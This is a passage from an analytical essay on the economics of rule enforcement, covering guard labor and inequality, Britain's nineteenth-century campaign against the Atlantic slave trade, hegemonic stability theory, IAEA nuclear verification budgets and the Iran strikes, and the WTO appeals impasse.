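These figures and the older series measure guard labor differently, so joining them would be a mistake. Petach and Wilson count only people employed in certain occupations, which excludes the unemployed and prisoners. Yet their figure for 1950 is higher than Bowles and Jayadev's for 1948, which includes both groups. Without the unemployed, the 1948 figure is 14.2 percent, over five points below Petach and Wilson's starting figure. Petach and Wilson must therefore be counting more jobs as guard labor, or classifying them differently.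 Joining the two series would show a rise from 6 percent in 1890 to 29 percent in 2017, but part of that rise would come from the change in definitions. The two series agree on the direction of change since the middle of the twentieth century.

Petach and Wilson's main contribution is to compare commuting zones within the country. A commuting zone is a group of neighbouring counties that forms one local labor market. Guard labor makes up a larger share of the labor force in zones with more unequal household incomes and more racial animosity, and a smaller share where more workers belong to unions. They also find that when the share of supervisors rises, the wages of everyone else fall. The model predicts this, because an employer who watches more closely can get the same effort with a smaller job premium.

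### Do supervisors discipline or coordinate?

Arnold Kling objected on the economics site Econlib (2007) that supervisors are the largest group in the count and may well add to output. He cited the economic historian Douglass North's estimate that half of American output is "transaction processing", the work that lets people trade and rely on property rights. North thought this work made production more efficient. Kling argued that if bosses merely took what others produced, firms could profit by employing fewer of them, and workers could quit and become their own bosses.

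North's estimate of one half and Bowles and Jayadev's estimate of one quarter measure different things. Bowles and Jayadev note that a supervisor's work is guard labor and the pay for it is a transaction cost, but the extra pay that keeps a worker diligent may be a transaction cost without being guard labor. Soldiers are guard labor, though it is hard to say which transactions they serve.

Kling also misreads the model, in which supervision does raise output because people who fear dismissal work harder. Bowles and Jayadev call guard labor unproductive in the classical economists' sense, but say this does not mean it is unnecessary. They object to the mix of supervision and pay. Higher wages and closer supervision both cost the employer money, but higher wages only transfer money to workers, while supervision uses up labor. An employer who minimises his own costs ignores that difference,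 and so ends up with what Bowles and Jayadev call "too much stick, not enough carrot". Employers could get the same output by paying a larger wage premium and hiring fewer supervisors. Many workers also cannot leave to become their own bosses, because they lack the money to buy the equipment.

American trucking offers evidence for both sides. In the 1980s, companies fitted lorries with trip recorders that logged speed and idle time. Companies could read the recorders only after the trip, so the recorders could not help dispatchers direct drivers and were useful only for checking on them. Drivers with recorders slowed down. Before the recorders, drivers who owned their lorries had competed successfully on the routes where drivers' and companies' interests conflicted most, much as Kling would expect. Afterwards they lost a significant part of the market. Although this supervision was purely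 discipline, it saved fuel and wear, so it did more than transfer income from drivers to company owners.

Comparisons between countries suggest that technology does not dictate how much supervision there is. In the United States, 39.2 percent of craft workers have authority over others, compared with 9.7 percent in Sweden. Surveys of African manufacturers found that supervisors' share of the workforce was two and a half times as large in Zambian firms as in Ghanaian firms, after adjusting for industry. Since Sweden is rich and has few supervisors, American firms probably don't need all of theirs. But these comparisons don't show how the extra supervisors spend their time. Bowles and Jayadev concede that foremen solve technical problems as well as watch workers, and that training and problem-solving may explain why richer countries have more supervisors relative to the unemployed. Nobody in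 this dispute has measured how supervisors divide their hours between the two kinds of work, so counting all of them as guards gives an upper limit on guard labor and counting none gives a lower limit.

### Guard labor and inequality

Bowles and Jayadev found data for seventeen advanced economies on every component of guard labor except police and private guards. The total ranged from about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and the United States. Spain and Greece also had high totals, mainly because unemployment there was high. Supervisors alone ranged from 4.4 percent in Sweden to about three times that in the United States.

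Countries with more income inequality had a larger share of guard labor, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation), but the comparison covers only eight countries. Four of them, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, are English-speaking countries with many supervisors, and the other four, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, are northern European welfare states. Any other difference between the two groups, such as the strength of their unions, could produce much the same pattern. Bowles and Jayadev say the basic result holds when the other advanced economies are added, but they give no correlation for the larger group. The international data also exclude police and private guards, so the correlation is mostly about managers.

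Figures for American states cover workers who are closer to guards in the everyday sense. The Society Pages, a sociology site, relays a finding that New York and Louisiana, where incomes are very unequal, employ twice as many security workers relative to their labor force as the more equal Idaho and New Hampshire. Quartz suggests affluence might explain some of the growth in such jobs, since a richer country has more casinos to guard and more arena owners worried about lawsuits.

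Bowles and Jayadev think that inequality which people regard as illegitimate is expensive to defend. Guard labor could also widen the gap in incomes, if more supervisors mean lower wages for everyone else, as Petach and Wilson found. Or a third factor may drive both. Geloso and Kufenko (2017), in *Inequality and Guard Labor, or Prohibition and Guard Labor?*, propose the war on drugs. People in an illegal trade cannot take their disputes to court, so they settle them by force. The violence erodes trust in the surrounding neighbourhoods, and ordinary firms respond by hiring guards and watching their staff more closely. Geloso and Kufenko found that measures of drug enforcement predicted guard labor better than inequality did, and that the link with inequality depended on whether they measured incomes before or after tax. However, if a count of guard labor includes police and prisoners, part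 of their result is automatic, because drug enforcement adds to the number of both.

None of these studies tested its claims by changing inequality or drug policy in some places and not others. Bowles and Jayadev say their patterns are enough "to suggest questions, not answers". But if Geloso and Kufenko are even partly right, enforcing a rule can force people who never broke it to pay for their own guards, and enforcement budgets don't include that cost.

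### What this says about policing competition

Neither series separates out the people who police limits on competition. A foreman enforces an employer's instructions, and most police work concerns theft and violence. Aircraft inspectors and people who test athletes' blood work mainly with things and data, so the rule Bowles and Jayadev used to identify supervisors would probably exclude them. Soldiers are harder to classify because some may enforce a treaty, while many serve in the arms competition that a treaty would limit.

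The count also covers chiefly the labor that enforcers use. It omits unpaid enforcement and most of what compliance, evasion and mistaken punishment cost everyone else. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that an American is more likely to call the police about a neighbour's noisy party, while a Swiss person might call the neighbour. A country may therefore have few guards because people follow the rules willingly or because citizens enforce them without pay.

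The 4 percent that remains after excluding supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed gives a rough idea of the police, courts and armed forces that specialised enforcers can call on when somebody refuses to pay a fine. Neither this figure nor the 26 percent measures the cost of restraining rivals.

The argument about sticks and carrots also applies to regulators. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, only the 1,000 a year spent on inspections uses up work that could have gone into something else. The inspectors' job premiums of 9,000 do not, but they look like the larger expense, so a regulator trying to protect its budget will be tempted to save on them. Private security in America has also saved on premiums. CEPR (2024), a think tank in Washington, describes an industry in which a few large employers can hold wages down and many small firms compete for local contracts. A guard on such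 pay has little to lose if he is caught taking a bribe.

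## Britain's suppression of the Atlantic slave trade, 1807 to 1867

In 1807 the British Parliament banned British subjects from the slave trade. British ships had carried 52 percent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. Few other countries followed, and Britain spent the next sixty years trying to make the rest do the same. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls this campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

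The ban put British planters at a disadvantage because they could no longer buy new slaves, while planters in Cuba, Brazil and the French colonies could. Over the next thirty-five years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in the competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850, Britain's share of the world's sugar was down to 15 percent. The West Indian planters came to support aggressive action against foreign slave traders because a ban that bound everyone would have removed their disadvantage.

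In that respect the ban resembled the helmet rule in hockey, but it was meant to protect the enslaved rather than the competitors. Planters and merchants may well have profited from the trade even when all of them took part. The trade left most people worse off only if the losses of the enslaved are counted.

### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They break the figure down as follows:

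| Source of loss | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Patrols, courts and diplomacy | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The slave trade itself, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |
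| Total as printed | 1.78 |

The items add up to 1.95. The difference from the stated total equals the entry for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out because it overlaps with the supplies to slave traders.

Enforcement in the narrow sense cost roughly 3 percent of one year's national income over the entire sixty years, or about one thirty-sixth of the printed total. This figure presumably includes the cash Britain paid other governments to sign treaties. The £20 million that Parliament granted slave owners in 1833 cost more, about 5 percent of that year's GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

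Several of the other items are debatable. Britain's decision to pay compensation for freeing the slaves in its own colonies was separate from its decision to police foreign ships. Most of the planters lived in England, so much of the money stayed in the country. Sugar was expensive partly because Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily than its own until 1846, and it could have sent out patrols without that tax. Without these two items, the total falls to 1.45 percent. Also removing the lost slave trade, which Britain gave up by obeying its own rule, lowers the total to 0.90 percent. If the estimates measure lost business and not lost income, even that is too high, because ships and capital that left the trade could earn money elsewhere.

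Almost all of the remaining 0.90 percent comes from the decline in trade with the West Indies. Part of this decline occurred because Britain complied while others did not. If Britain had stopped the foreign slave trade in 1815, rival planters would have run short of labour too, and the British colonies would have lost less of the market. Even spending ten times as much on enforcement would have cost less than these losses. But for much of the period the navy was short of legal authority as well as ships, and more spending could not easily have secured that authority.

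Kaufmann and Pape's figure of 5,000 British deaths includes army garrisons in West Africa, inland expeditions and court officials in Sierra Leone as well as the navy, and most of the dead died of disease. The National Archives' *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, a description of a book by the naval historian Anthony Sullivan, gives more than 1,500 naval deaths. Estimates of the squadron's death rate also differ. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that it had fallen from 5 percent in 1845 to 2 percent in 1847, but the historian Philip Curtin puts the average closer to 20 percent, according to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), a critical study of the campaign against the trade to Brazil.

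These figures exclude the risk of war. The patrols contributed to war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853. French anger at British searches also helped keep Britain and France estranged for several years. Kaufmann and Pape think this estrangement pushed Britain towards Russia and so contributed indirectly to the Crimean War, though the link to the war is hard to test.

### Flags, courts and faster ships

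During the Napoleonic Wars, international law allowed the Royal Navy to search foreign slave ships because Britain was at war. That right ended with the peace. In 1817 a British judge, Sir William Scott, ruled in *Le Louis* that Britain could not search another country's ships in peacetime without that country's consent. The Royal Navy was strong enough to satisfy hegemonic stability theory, the view that international rules last when one dominant state upholds them, but Britain now needed a treaty with each country whose ships it wanted to search.

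Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands signed treaties with Britain against the slave trade in 1817, after what an essay in Boston Review describes as a mixture of threats, bribery and moral persuasion. Each treaty allowed each country's navy to search the other's merchant ships and set up mixed courts to try the ships they seized. Each country appointed a judge, and if the two disagreed, they drew lots to decide which country's arbitrator would cast the deciding vote. When a court condemned a ship, it freed the slaves and auctioned the vessel. The governments shared the proceeds with the crew that captured it, which gave sailors on the patrols some financial incentive to seize slave ships.

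The courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people. The court at Freetown in Sierra Leone handled over 500 of them. For long periods it was international in name only, because other governments were slow to replace judges who died or left. Some of the people freed in Cuba and Brazil went into apprenticeships that hardly differed from slavery. Those who landed in Sierra Leone had a much better chance of staying free, though few returned home.

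Slave traders soon exploited gaps in the treaties. Portugal allowed searches only north of the equator. A ship caught before it had loaded its slaves could often escape condemnation, even if it was plainly fitted out to carry them. Traders also falsified papers or changed flags, and the courts had to decide which country a ship belonged to before they could try it. In 1834 the navy took the captured *Maria da Gloria* to the court in Rio de Janeiro, which declined the case because the ship was Portuguese, not Brazilian. Lieutenant Joseph Denman then had to sail it back across the Atlantic to Sierra Leone, and 78 of the roughly 400 slaves on board died on the way.

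Britain responded with equipment clauses, which let a court condemn an empty ship if it was obviously fitted out for slaving. Spain accepted a model treaty in 1835. Portugal refused, so in 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slavers, including empty ones, and try them in British courts. Portugal protested, but signed a stricter treaty in 1842, and the trade under its flag dropped sharply.

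Slave traders could still use the American flag. The United States had banned slave imports in 1808 but refused to let Britain search its ships, and its own patrols were weak. France had agreed to mutual searches in 1831 but suspended the agreement in 1845 after British seizures angered the French public.

British law also restrained the navy. In 1840 Denman blockaded the slaving station at Gallinas in West Africa, captured fifteen vessels and destroyed the buildings where traders held slaves. Two years later the government's lawyers withdrew their support for such raids, and one of the traders sued Denman for damage to his property. Denman won, but the case took six years, and other officers became more cautious. The threat of a lawsuit, which protected innocent shipowners from careless seizures, also benefited guilty ones.

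The traders outran the patrols in fast ships from Baltimore and used slow, outdated ships as decoys. One commodore, Francis Collier, turned a captured fast ship into a patrol ship, the *Black Joke*, and urged the Admiralty to do the same with others. The Independent reports that the Admiralty refused, and that many captured ships returned to slave traders through third parties. The traders also formed an association to spread their losses and bought insurance against capture.

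Insurance and pooling let a trader treat capture as an ordinary business cost. Suppose he loses his whole outlay if the navy takes his ship, and makes a profit of 30 percent if it gets through. With a chance of capture p, he breaks even when

(1 − p) × 1.3 = 1,

which gives a p of about 23 percent. One naval historian estimated that the patrols stopped only about a tenth of the traffic. In the best years the mixed courts dealt with one in every five or six ships in the trade, which is still below 23 percent. Captures must have raised the price of slaves, and so reduced the number sold, but they did not make the business unprofitable. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, cited a maxim of the customs service that nobody could suppress an illicit trade with profits above 30 percent.

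Britain's treaty rights against Brazilian ships expired in 1845. The foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, relied instead on an 1826 treaty in which Brazil had agreed to treat slaving as piracy. The Aberdeen Act of 1845 authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slavers and try them in British courts, although the government's lawyers later doubted that it was legal.

A year later Parliament voted to phase out the extra duties on foreign sugar. Brazilian and Cuban planters sold more sugar and wanted more slaves, so British sugar purchases were helping to fund the slave trade that Britain was trying to stop. By the late 1840s slave traders were shipping over 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the trade's peak in the 1780s.

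Over the whole campaign, the West Africa Squadron captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* compares this with an estimated 3.2 million people whom traders took from West Africa between 1808 and 1863. The squadron freed fewer than one in twenty. The comparison leaves out voyages that traders never attempted for fear of capture and ships that the navy seized before they had taken captives aboard.

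### Why Parliament kept the patrols

By the late 1840s there was a strong case for giving up. A Commons committee under William Hutt, a supporter of free trade, recommended withdrawing the squadron in 1848. Senior admirals complained that it drained ships from more important work. In 1850 Hutt moved that Britain end its patrols off Africa and the treaty commitments behind them, and he won twice as much support as in 1848. The government defeated him by 232 votes to 154:

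| | To end the patrols | To keep them |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Whigs | 48 | 176 |
| Peelites (free-trade Conservatives) | 17 | 23 |
| Protectionists (other Conservatives) | 89 | 33 |

The motion would have passed if forty members had changed sides. It would probably have won more votes if the prime minister, Lord John Russell, and the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, had not threatened to resign. Their threat also makes the party split hard to interpret, since a Protectionist could vote against the patrols simply to bring down the government.

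Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence to the balance of power at home. The abolitionists' core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They made up about 21 percent of the electorate after the 1832 reform. Between 1835 and 1857 the two main parties' vote shares differed by only 4 to 16 percentage points, so a party that lost the Dissenters could lose power. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to cut the duties on foreign sugar, most of it grown by slaves. The Conservative leader, Robert Peel, sided with the abolitionists, thirty-three Whig members deserted their party, and the government fell.

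Kaufmann and Pape call the abolitionists' arrangement with political parties a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, two groups trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The abolitionists agreed on little except slavery and had few votes to trade, so a party that wanted their support had to accept their programme and hope to gain popularity and legitimacy from it.

Many Dissenters were willing to pay for the campaign because they believed that God would punish England for tolerating slavery, and they saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established church as parts of one corrupt order. Failure abroad did not weaken that motive. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that the lack of foreign help may even have strengthened British resolve, because nobody was arguing over fair shares of the burden and the campaign had become a matter of national prestige. Habit also played a part, since the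 Foreign Office had run a Slave Trade Department since 1821.

The economists Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the parliamentary votes on the patrols in *The Long Campaign* (2025). According to Marginal Revolution's summary, the main factor behind support was ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade. This need not contradict Kaufmann and Pape. Members who hated the slave trade and members who feared their Dissenting voters would both have voted to keep the squadron, and the voters themselves were acting on principle.

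Voters therefore rewarded governments for fighting the slave trade even when they were doing it badly. This kept Britain enforcing the ban for decades but gave it little reason to look for better methods. Voters' patience had limits, however, and popular support for cheap sugar was enough to defeat the abolitionists in 1846. By contrast, the patrols cost so little that few people outside Parliament had reason to campaign against them.

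### Closing the markets in Brazil and Cuba

Palmerston had meanwhile moved part of the campaign to the coast of Brazil. From 1849 he sent warships freed up after a blockade of Buenos Aires, and a well-placed local informant told them where to look. By June 1850 the warships were entering Brazilian harbours, and one exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. On 11 July the emperor's Council of State met and began abolishing the trade. A new law followed in September, and by 1853 slave imports had almost stopped.

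Brazil had already outlawed the trade in 1831, but its officials ignored the law, and The Spectator puts imports between 1831 and 1850 at 750,000 people. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that naval force worked in 1850 because Brazil had changed. The revolts of the 1830s were over, and the government was now strong enough to enforce a ban. Many planters were deep in debt to the slave traders, most of whom were Portuguese. Ministers expected a war with Argentina and did not want Britain as an enemy too, and they feared for Brazil's commerce and its standing abroad. The foreign minister asked the deputies whether Brazil could "resist the torrent".

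Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. They count the closing of the Brazilian and Cuban markets as Britain's work because Britain had coerced both. Gwee and Tan assess the British patrols and Brazil's law against the trade separately, and find that the patrols had at best a modest effect while the law had a large one. The historian Leslie Bethell concludes that British naval action at least greatly hastened Brazil's decision.

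The evidence suggests that the trade ended mainly because the slave markets closed, and that Britain deserves much of the credit for when Brazil closed its own. Intercepting ships off Africa cost the traders money but did not reduce the demand for slaves. The raids on Brazilian ports gave the Brazilian government a reason to end the trade. Only that government could police the country's beaches and slave markets year after year, and buyers could not evade it by using ships under another flag. Brazil had ignored its own law against the trade for nineteen years, so without the raids it could have waited a long time to act, though how long is unknown.

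Cuba was the last large market, and most of its slaves arrived under the American flag. In 1858 Britain began searching ships in Cuban waters, but stopped when the American reaction raised fears that the United States might seize the island. In 1862, during the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln's government reversed the American position and signed a treaty that allowed mutual searches. After that, no flag protected slave ships from the patrols. Opinion in Cuba had also turned against the trade. Officials there began to arrest slave traders on shore, and in 1867 Cuba banned further imports.

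### Suppression and empire

French and American critics at the time suspected that Britain wanted the right of search to control the seas. Later historians have also questioned Britain's motives. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, writes that a reforming wing of the British ruling class adopted abolition as a fitting goal of imperial policy after losing the American colonies. He adds that in 1807 Parliament knew the United States was about to ban slave imports and did not want the Americans to take the moral credit.

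Lagos, on the West African coast, is the clearest case of suppression leading to conquest. Britain intervened there in 1851 to install a ruler who would cooperate against the slave trade, intervened again in 1853, and annexed the territory in 1861. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* attributes the annexation to the limits of military force, since each intervention failed to settle the matter and led to another.

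Kaufmann and Pape reply that Britain's West African bases had almost no use except against slavers. They lay thousands of miles from the main trade routes, and Lagos was the first with much commercial promise. The bases did become useful in the 1880s, when European powers divided up Africa, but nobody could have foreseen that in 1807. This is a good answer to the claim that Britain fought the slave trade for the sake of empire, but it does not answer the weaker criticism that the campaign gave Britain bases and a habit of intervention, which later governments could use for conquest. Kaufmann and Pape's table counts only losses to Britain, so it leaves out the harm to Africans who came under British rule.

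## The United States as enforcer of nuclear and trade rules

After 1945 the United States took over much of the role that Britain had played in the nineteenth century. It had the largest economy and the strongest navy, and it helped found the bodies that police world trade and nuclear material. Political scientists use the term hegemon for a state that can enforce rules on others largely by itself. Hegemonic stability theory is based mainly on these two countries, a small sample.

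### The leader that pays

The theory began with the economist Charles Kindleberger's *The World in Depression* (1973), which argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country would stabilise the world economy. A stabiliser had to keep its own market open when others needed to sell, lend abroad when private lenders withdrew, and supply cash in a banking panic. Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States could afford it but was unwilling. A stable system would have been a public good, benefiting every country, including those that paid nothing towards it, so each had a reason to leave the job to others.

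Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) explains who pays for a public good when countries differ in size. Suppose spending an extra 1 on defence is worth 5 to an alliance with no forces, and this value falls by 1 for every 20 the alliance already spends. The alliance as a whole should spend 80. A large member that receives half the benefit stops at 60, where another 1 is worth 2 to the alliance but only 1 to itself. Ten small members that receive 5 percent each would gain only 0.10 from spending another 1, so they spend nothing. The alliance has too little defence, and the large member pays for all of it while receiving half the benefit.

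Olson and Zeckhauser were responding to American complaints about paying too much for international ventures, especially the defence of allies. They found support for both predictions in data from NATO and the United Nations. Allies do spend money on defence, partly because an army also serves purposes that matter only to its own country. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008) reviews the evidence against the argument and concludes that it is still unclear what it means to call America's allies free riders.

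Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that the cost of keeping an international order in place tends to grow faster than the leading state's ability to pay for it. Rivals copy the leader's technology and become more expensive to restrain, while the leader's own citizens want more private consumption and public services. If enforcement takes 5 percent of national income and its cost grows by 3 percent a year while income grows by 2 percent, it will take about 8 percent after fifty years and 13 percent after a hundred. The leader must then raise more money, give up commitments or fight the challenger while it still can.

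### Snidal's reply

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, pointed out that the theory has a benevolent and a coercive version, which make different predictions. A benevolent hegemon provides order on its own because it gains enough to make that worthwhile, and smaller states benefit without contributing. A coercive hegemon makes the others contribute, and may take more from them than providing order requires.

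Suppose keeping order costs 100 a year and is worth 300 to all states together. A state that receives 40 percent of the benefit gains 120, so it will pay the whole cost and still be 20 ahead. The other states gain 180 and pay nothing. If the first state's share falls to 25 percent, order is worth only 75 to it, and it will no longer pay alone. The threshold is one third, so a small drop in its share can end the arrangement abruptly.

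In the coercive version, the same state can keep providing order with 25 percent of the benefit if it can collect a little over 25 from the other states, plus the cost of collection. The others gain 225 from order, so they would still be much better off than without it. But a hegemon that could collect 25 might also be able to collect 250, which would leave them worse off than with no order at all. The hegemon's power over other states matters much more here than its share of the benefit.

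Snidal's main objection was that both versions assume states cannot act together. Suppose the state with 25 percent has a neighbour with 20 percent. Order is worth 75 to the first and 60 to the second, so they gain 35 between them if they share the cost of 100. Neither is worse off as long as the larger state contributes between 40 and 75. Neither can free ride, because the order collapses if either stops contributing. On this argument, the decline of a hegemon need not end cooperation, and may distribute its costs more fairly.

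The bargain becomes harder when a third state has 15 percent of the benefit. Any two of the three can then cover the cost, since even the two smallest gain a combined 105. Each may therefore hold out in the hope that the other two will cover it. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, found Snidal's own defence of his claim faulty but built another model that supports it. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* makes a related proposal, that several great powers can act as a "group hegemon" if an institution organises them. Without such an institution, they distrust each other, lack reliable information and break agreements when it suits them.

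Robert Keohane explained why such an institution might already exist. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) asked why states want common rules as well as who supplies them, and his book *After Hegemony* (1984) argued that institutions can survive the hegemon that built them. Institutions give states information about each other's conduct and make later bargains easier to reach. Keeping an institution also costs less than creating one. In the example, suppose founding the order costs another 50 in its first year and the two states consider only that year. They would not found it, because they would pay 150 for a benefit of 135. But if a hegemon has already paid the founding cost, they will pay 100 a year to keep it.

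### The cost of watching

These models represent the resources needed to keep order as a single quantity, but enforcing a rule against nuclear weapons involves two very different jobs: monitoring what states do with nuclear material and compelling those that break the rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the monitoring. Under a system known as safeguards, its inspectors check that states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting material from their power stations and laboratories.

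Member states set aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). That is 39 percent of the agency's operational budget. The agency estimates that it needs €223.7 million in full, and it has to seek about €51 million of the shortfall from voluntary contributions. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards to 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. At the 2026 budget, a similar number of checks would cost less than €60,000 each, including the laboratories and headquarters staff that support them.

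Governments underfund even this work. They froze the agency's budget for 2026 in cash terms, and the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, complained that the draft for 2027 would withhold the usual 3.8 percent price adjustment for a second year. Together, the two freezes would leave the agency's 2027 budget about 7 percent lower than it would have been with full adjustment. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is still growing. In the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), the European Union warned that repeated freezes were real cuts and could not continue for long, but agreed to support the draft. Some members also pay late. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts the unpaid dues for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total.

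Olson and Zeckhauser predicted this shortage, though the sums are so small that a single rich country could make up the difference.

### The cost of compelling

The cost of compelling countries to comply is harder to add up, because no agency has a budget for it. Sanctions cost the American treasury little to impose. The main losses fall on the people of the target country and on firms elsewhere that can no longer trade with it. Lost trade also made up most of the cost of Britain's campaign against the slave trade. The United States shifts part of the cost to other countries by threatening to punish foreign banks and companies that deal with Iran, which is what Snidal calls coercive leadership.

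Force requires equipment that takes decades to develop. Each B-2 bomber that the United States used against Iran in June 2025 had cost more than $2 billion by the late 1990s, including development. That is roughly the cost of twelve years of nuclear verification at the present budget. But the United States did not buy the bombers mainly to enforce nuclear rules, so only a small part of their price counts as a cost of enforcement. Any estimate of what American enforcement costs has the same problem, because one military defends the country, protects allies and punishes rule-breakers.

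The two jobs also depend on each other because, as with inspecting firms, deterrence requires both a chance of detection, which watching provides, and a penalty, which compelling provides. The IAEA could see that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent but had no means of stopping it. A 2015 agreement, from which the United States withdrew in 2018, had set a limit of 3.67 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of the 60 percent material, which the agency estimates could make up to ten weapons if enriched further.

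That month Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a twelve-day war. The IAEA (2025) was back at the Bushehr power station by late August for two inspections. By November its inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones, according to its director general, Rafael Grossi. On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes began a second war and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

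Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September 2026. The same month, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In its report of 13 November, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency also mentioned an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never visited. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

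Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was permanently over and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that the inspection request was probably meant to reveal how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Whether or not he believes this, a government has less reason to admit inspectors if it expects their findings to guide the next air raid. Other governments with something to hide can draw the same conclusion.

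The strikes may still have delayed an Iranian bomb. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. But the agency has lost track of the uranium, which takes up little space and could be moved without rebuilding anything. Supporters of the strikes can fairly reply that years of inspection had not stopped Iran from producing it. American officials have since put more emphasis on sanctions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November 2026 that military action was no longer necessary because the economic pain was so great. That pressure may bring Iran to an agreement, but inspectors would need to verify it.

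### A trade court without judges

Tariffs can resemble the other practices that need limits. A large country may gain by taxing imports while others keep their markets open, but most countries lose when all of them do it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) limits tariffs, and its panels rule on complaints about breaches. The losing side may appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges. If a country ignores a final ruling, the WTO can only authorise the winner to raise its own tariffs in return. A small country that retaliates against a large one may hurt itself more, so the system has always relied heavily on its strongest members' willingness to obey.

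The United States has used the WTO's dispute system more than anyone else, with 124 complaints compared with the European Union's 114. It has also disabled the system by refusing to approve new Appellate Body judges as the old ones' terms ended. Appointments require every member's agreement, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear an appeal. A country that loses before a panel can now prevent the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 of these "appeals into the void", four of them in the past year.

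The United States argues that the judges went beyond the agreements and created rights and obligations that members had never accepted, and it lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Not all the other members have rejected this criticism, and many want reform, but they dispute whether one member should be able to close the court while they discuss it. On 25 September 2026, the United States blocked the appointment of judges for the hundredth time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026). According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Colombia tried again on 24 November on behalf of 132 members, and the United States refused for the 102nd time.

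At the same meeting Brazil asked for a panel to examine two American duties on its goods, of 25 percent and 12.5 percent. The United States objected. WTO rules let a member block the first request for a panel but not the second, so Brazil can probably get one by asking again. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and Brazil will have no WTO authority to retaliate. The United States would then be judge in its own case, a position Locke objected to an absolute monarch holding.

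Other members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which took effect on 30 April 2020. Countries that join it can send appeals to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought it to 62 members with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The members include the European Union and its member states, China, Japan, Britain, Canada, Brazil and Australia. The United States has not joined, and neither has India, which is not among the participants listed in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026).

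The arrangement applies only when both sides of a dispute belong to it. If complainants and defendants were drawn independently and in proportion to their trade, both would be members in about 36 percent of disputes. La Nación's *La Unión Europea lidera una iniciativa para sostener el sistema de comercio* describes the arrangement's two rulings so far. The first, in 2022, was on a dispute between Colombia and the European Union over duties on frozen potatoes. The second, in 2025, was on a dispute between the European Union and China over Chinese court orders that stopped European companies from pursuing patent cases abroad.

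Two rulings in six years is not many, but in EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, the WTO's director-general argues that the real success is members' promise not to appeal into the void, rather than the number of appeals. Countries also still bring cases, and they started 22 new disputes in the two years to March 2026. Over the same period, members accepted panel reports in five disputes without appeal and settled eight others among themselves. Some of those settlements may be worse for the weaker side than a ruling would have been, since it had to bargain without a dependable court to turn to.

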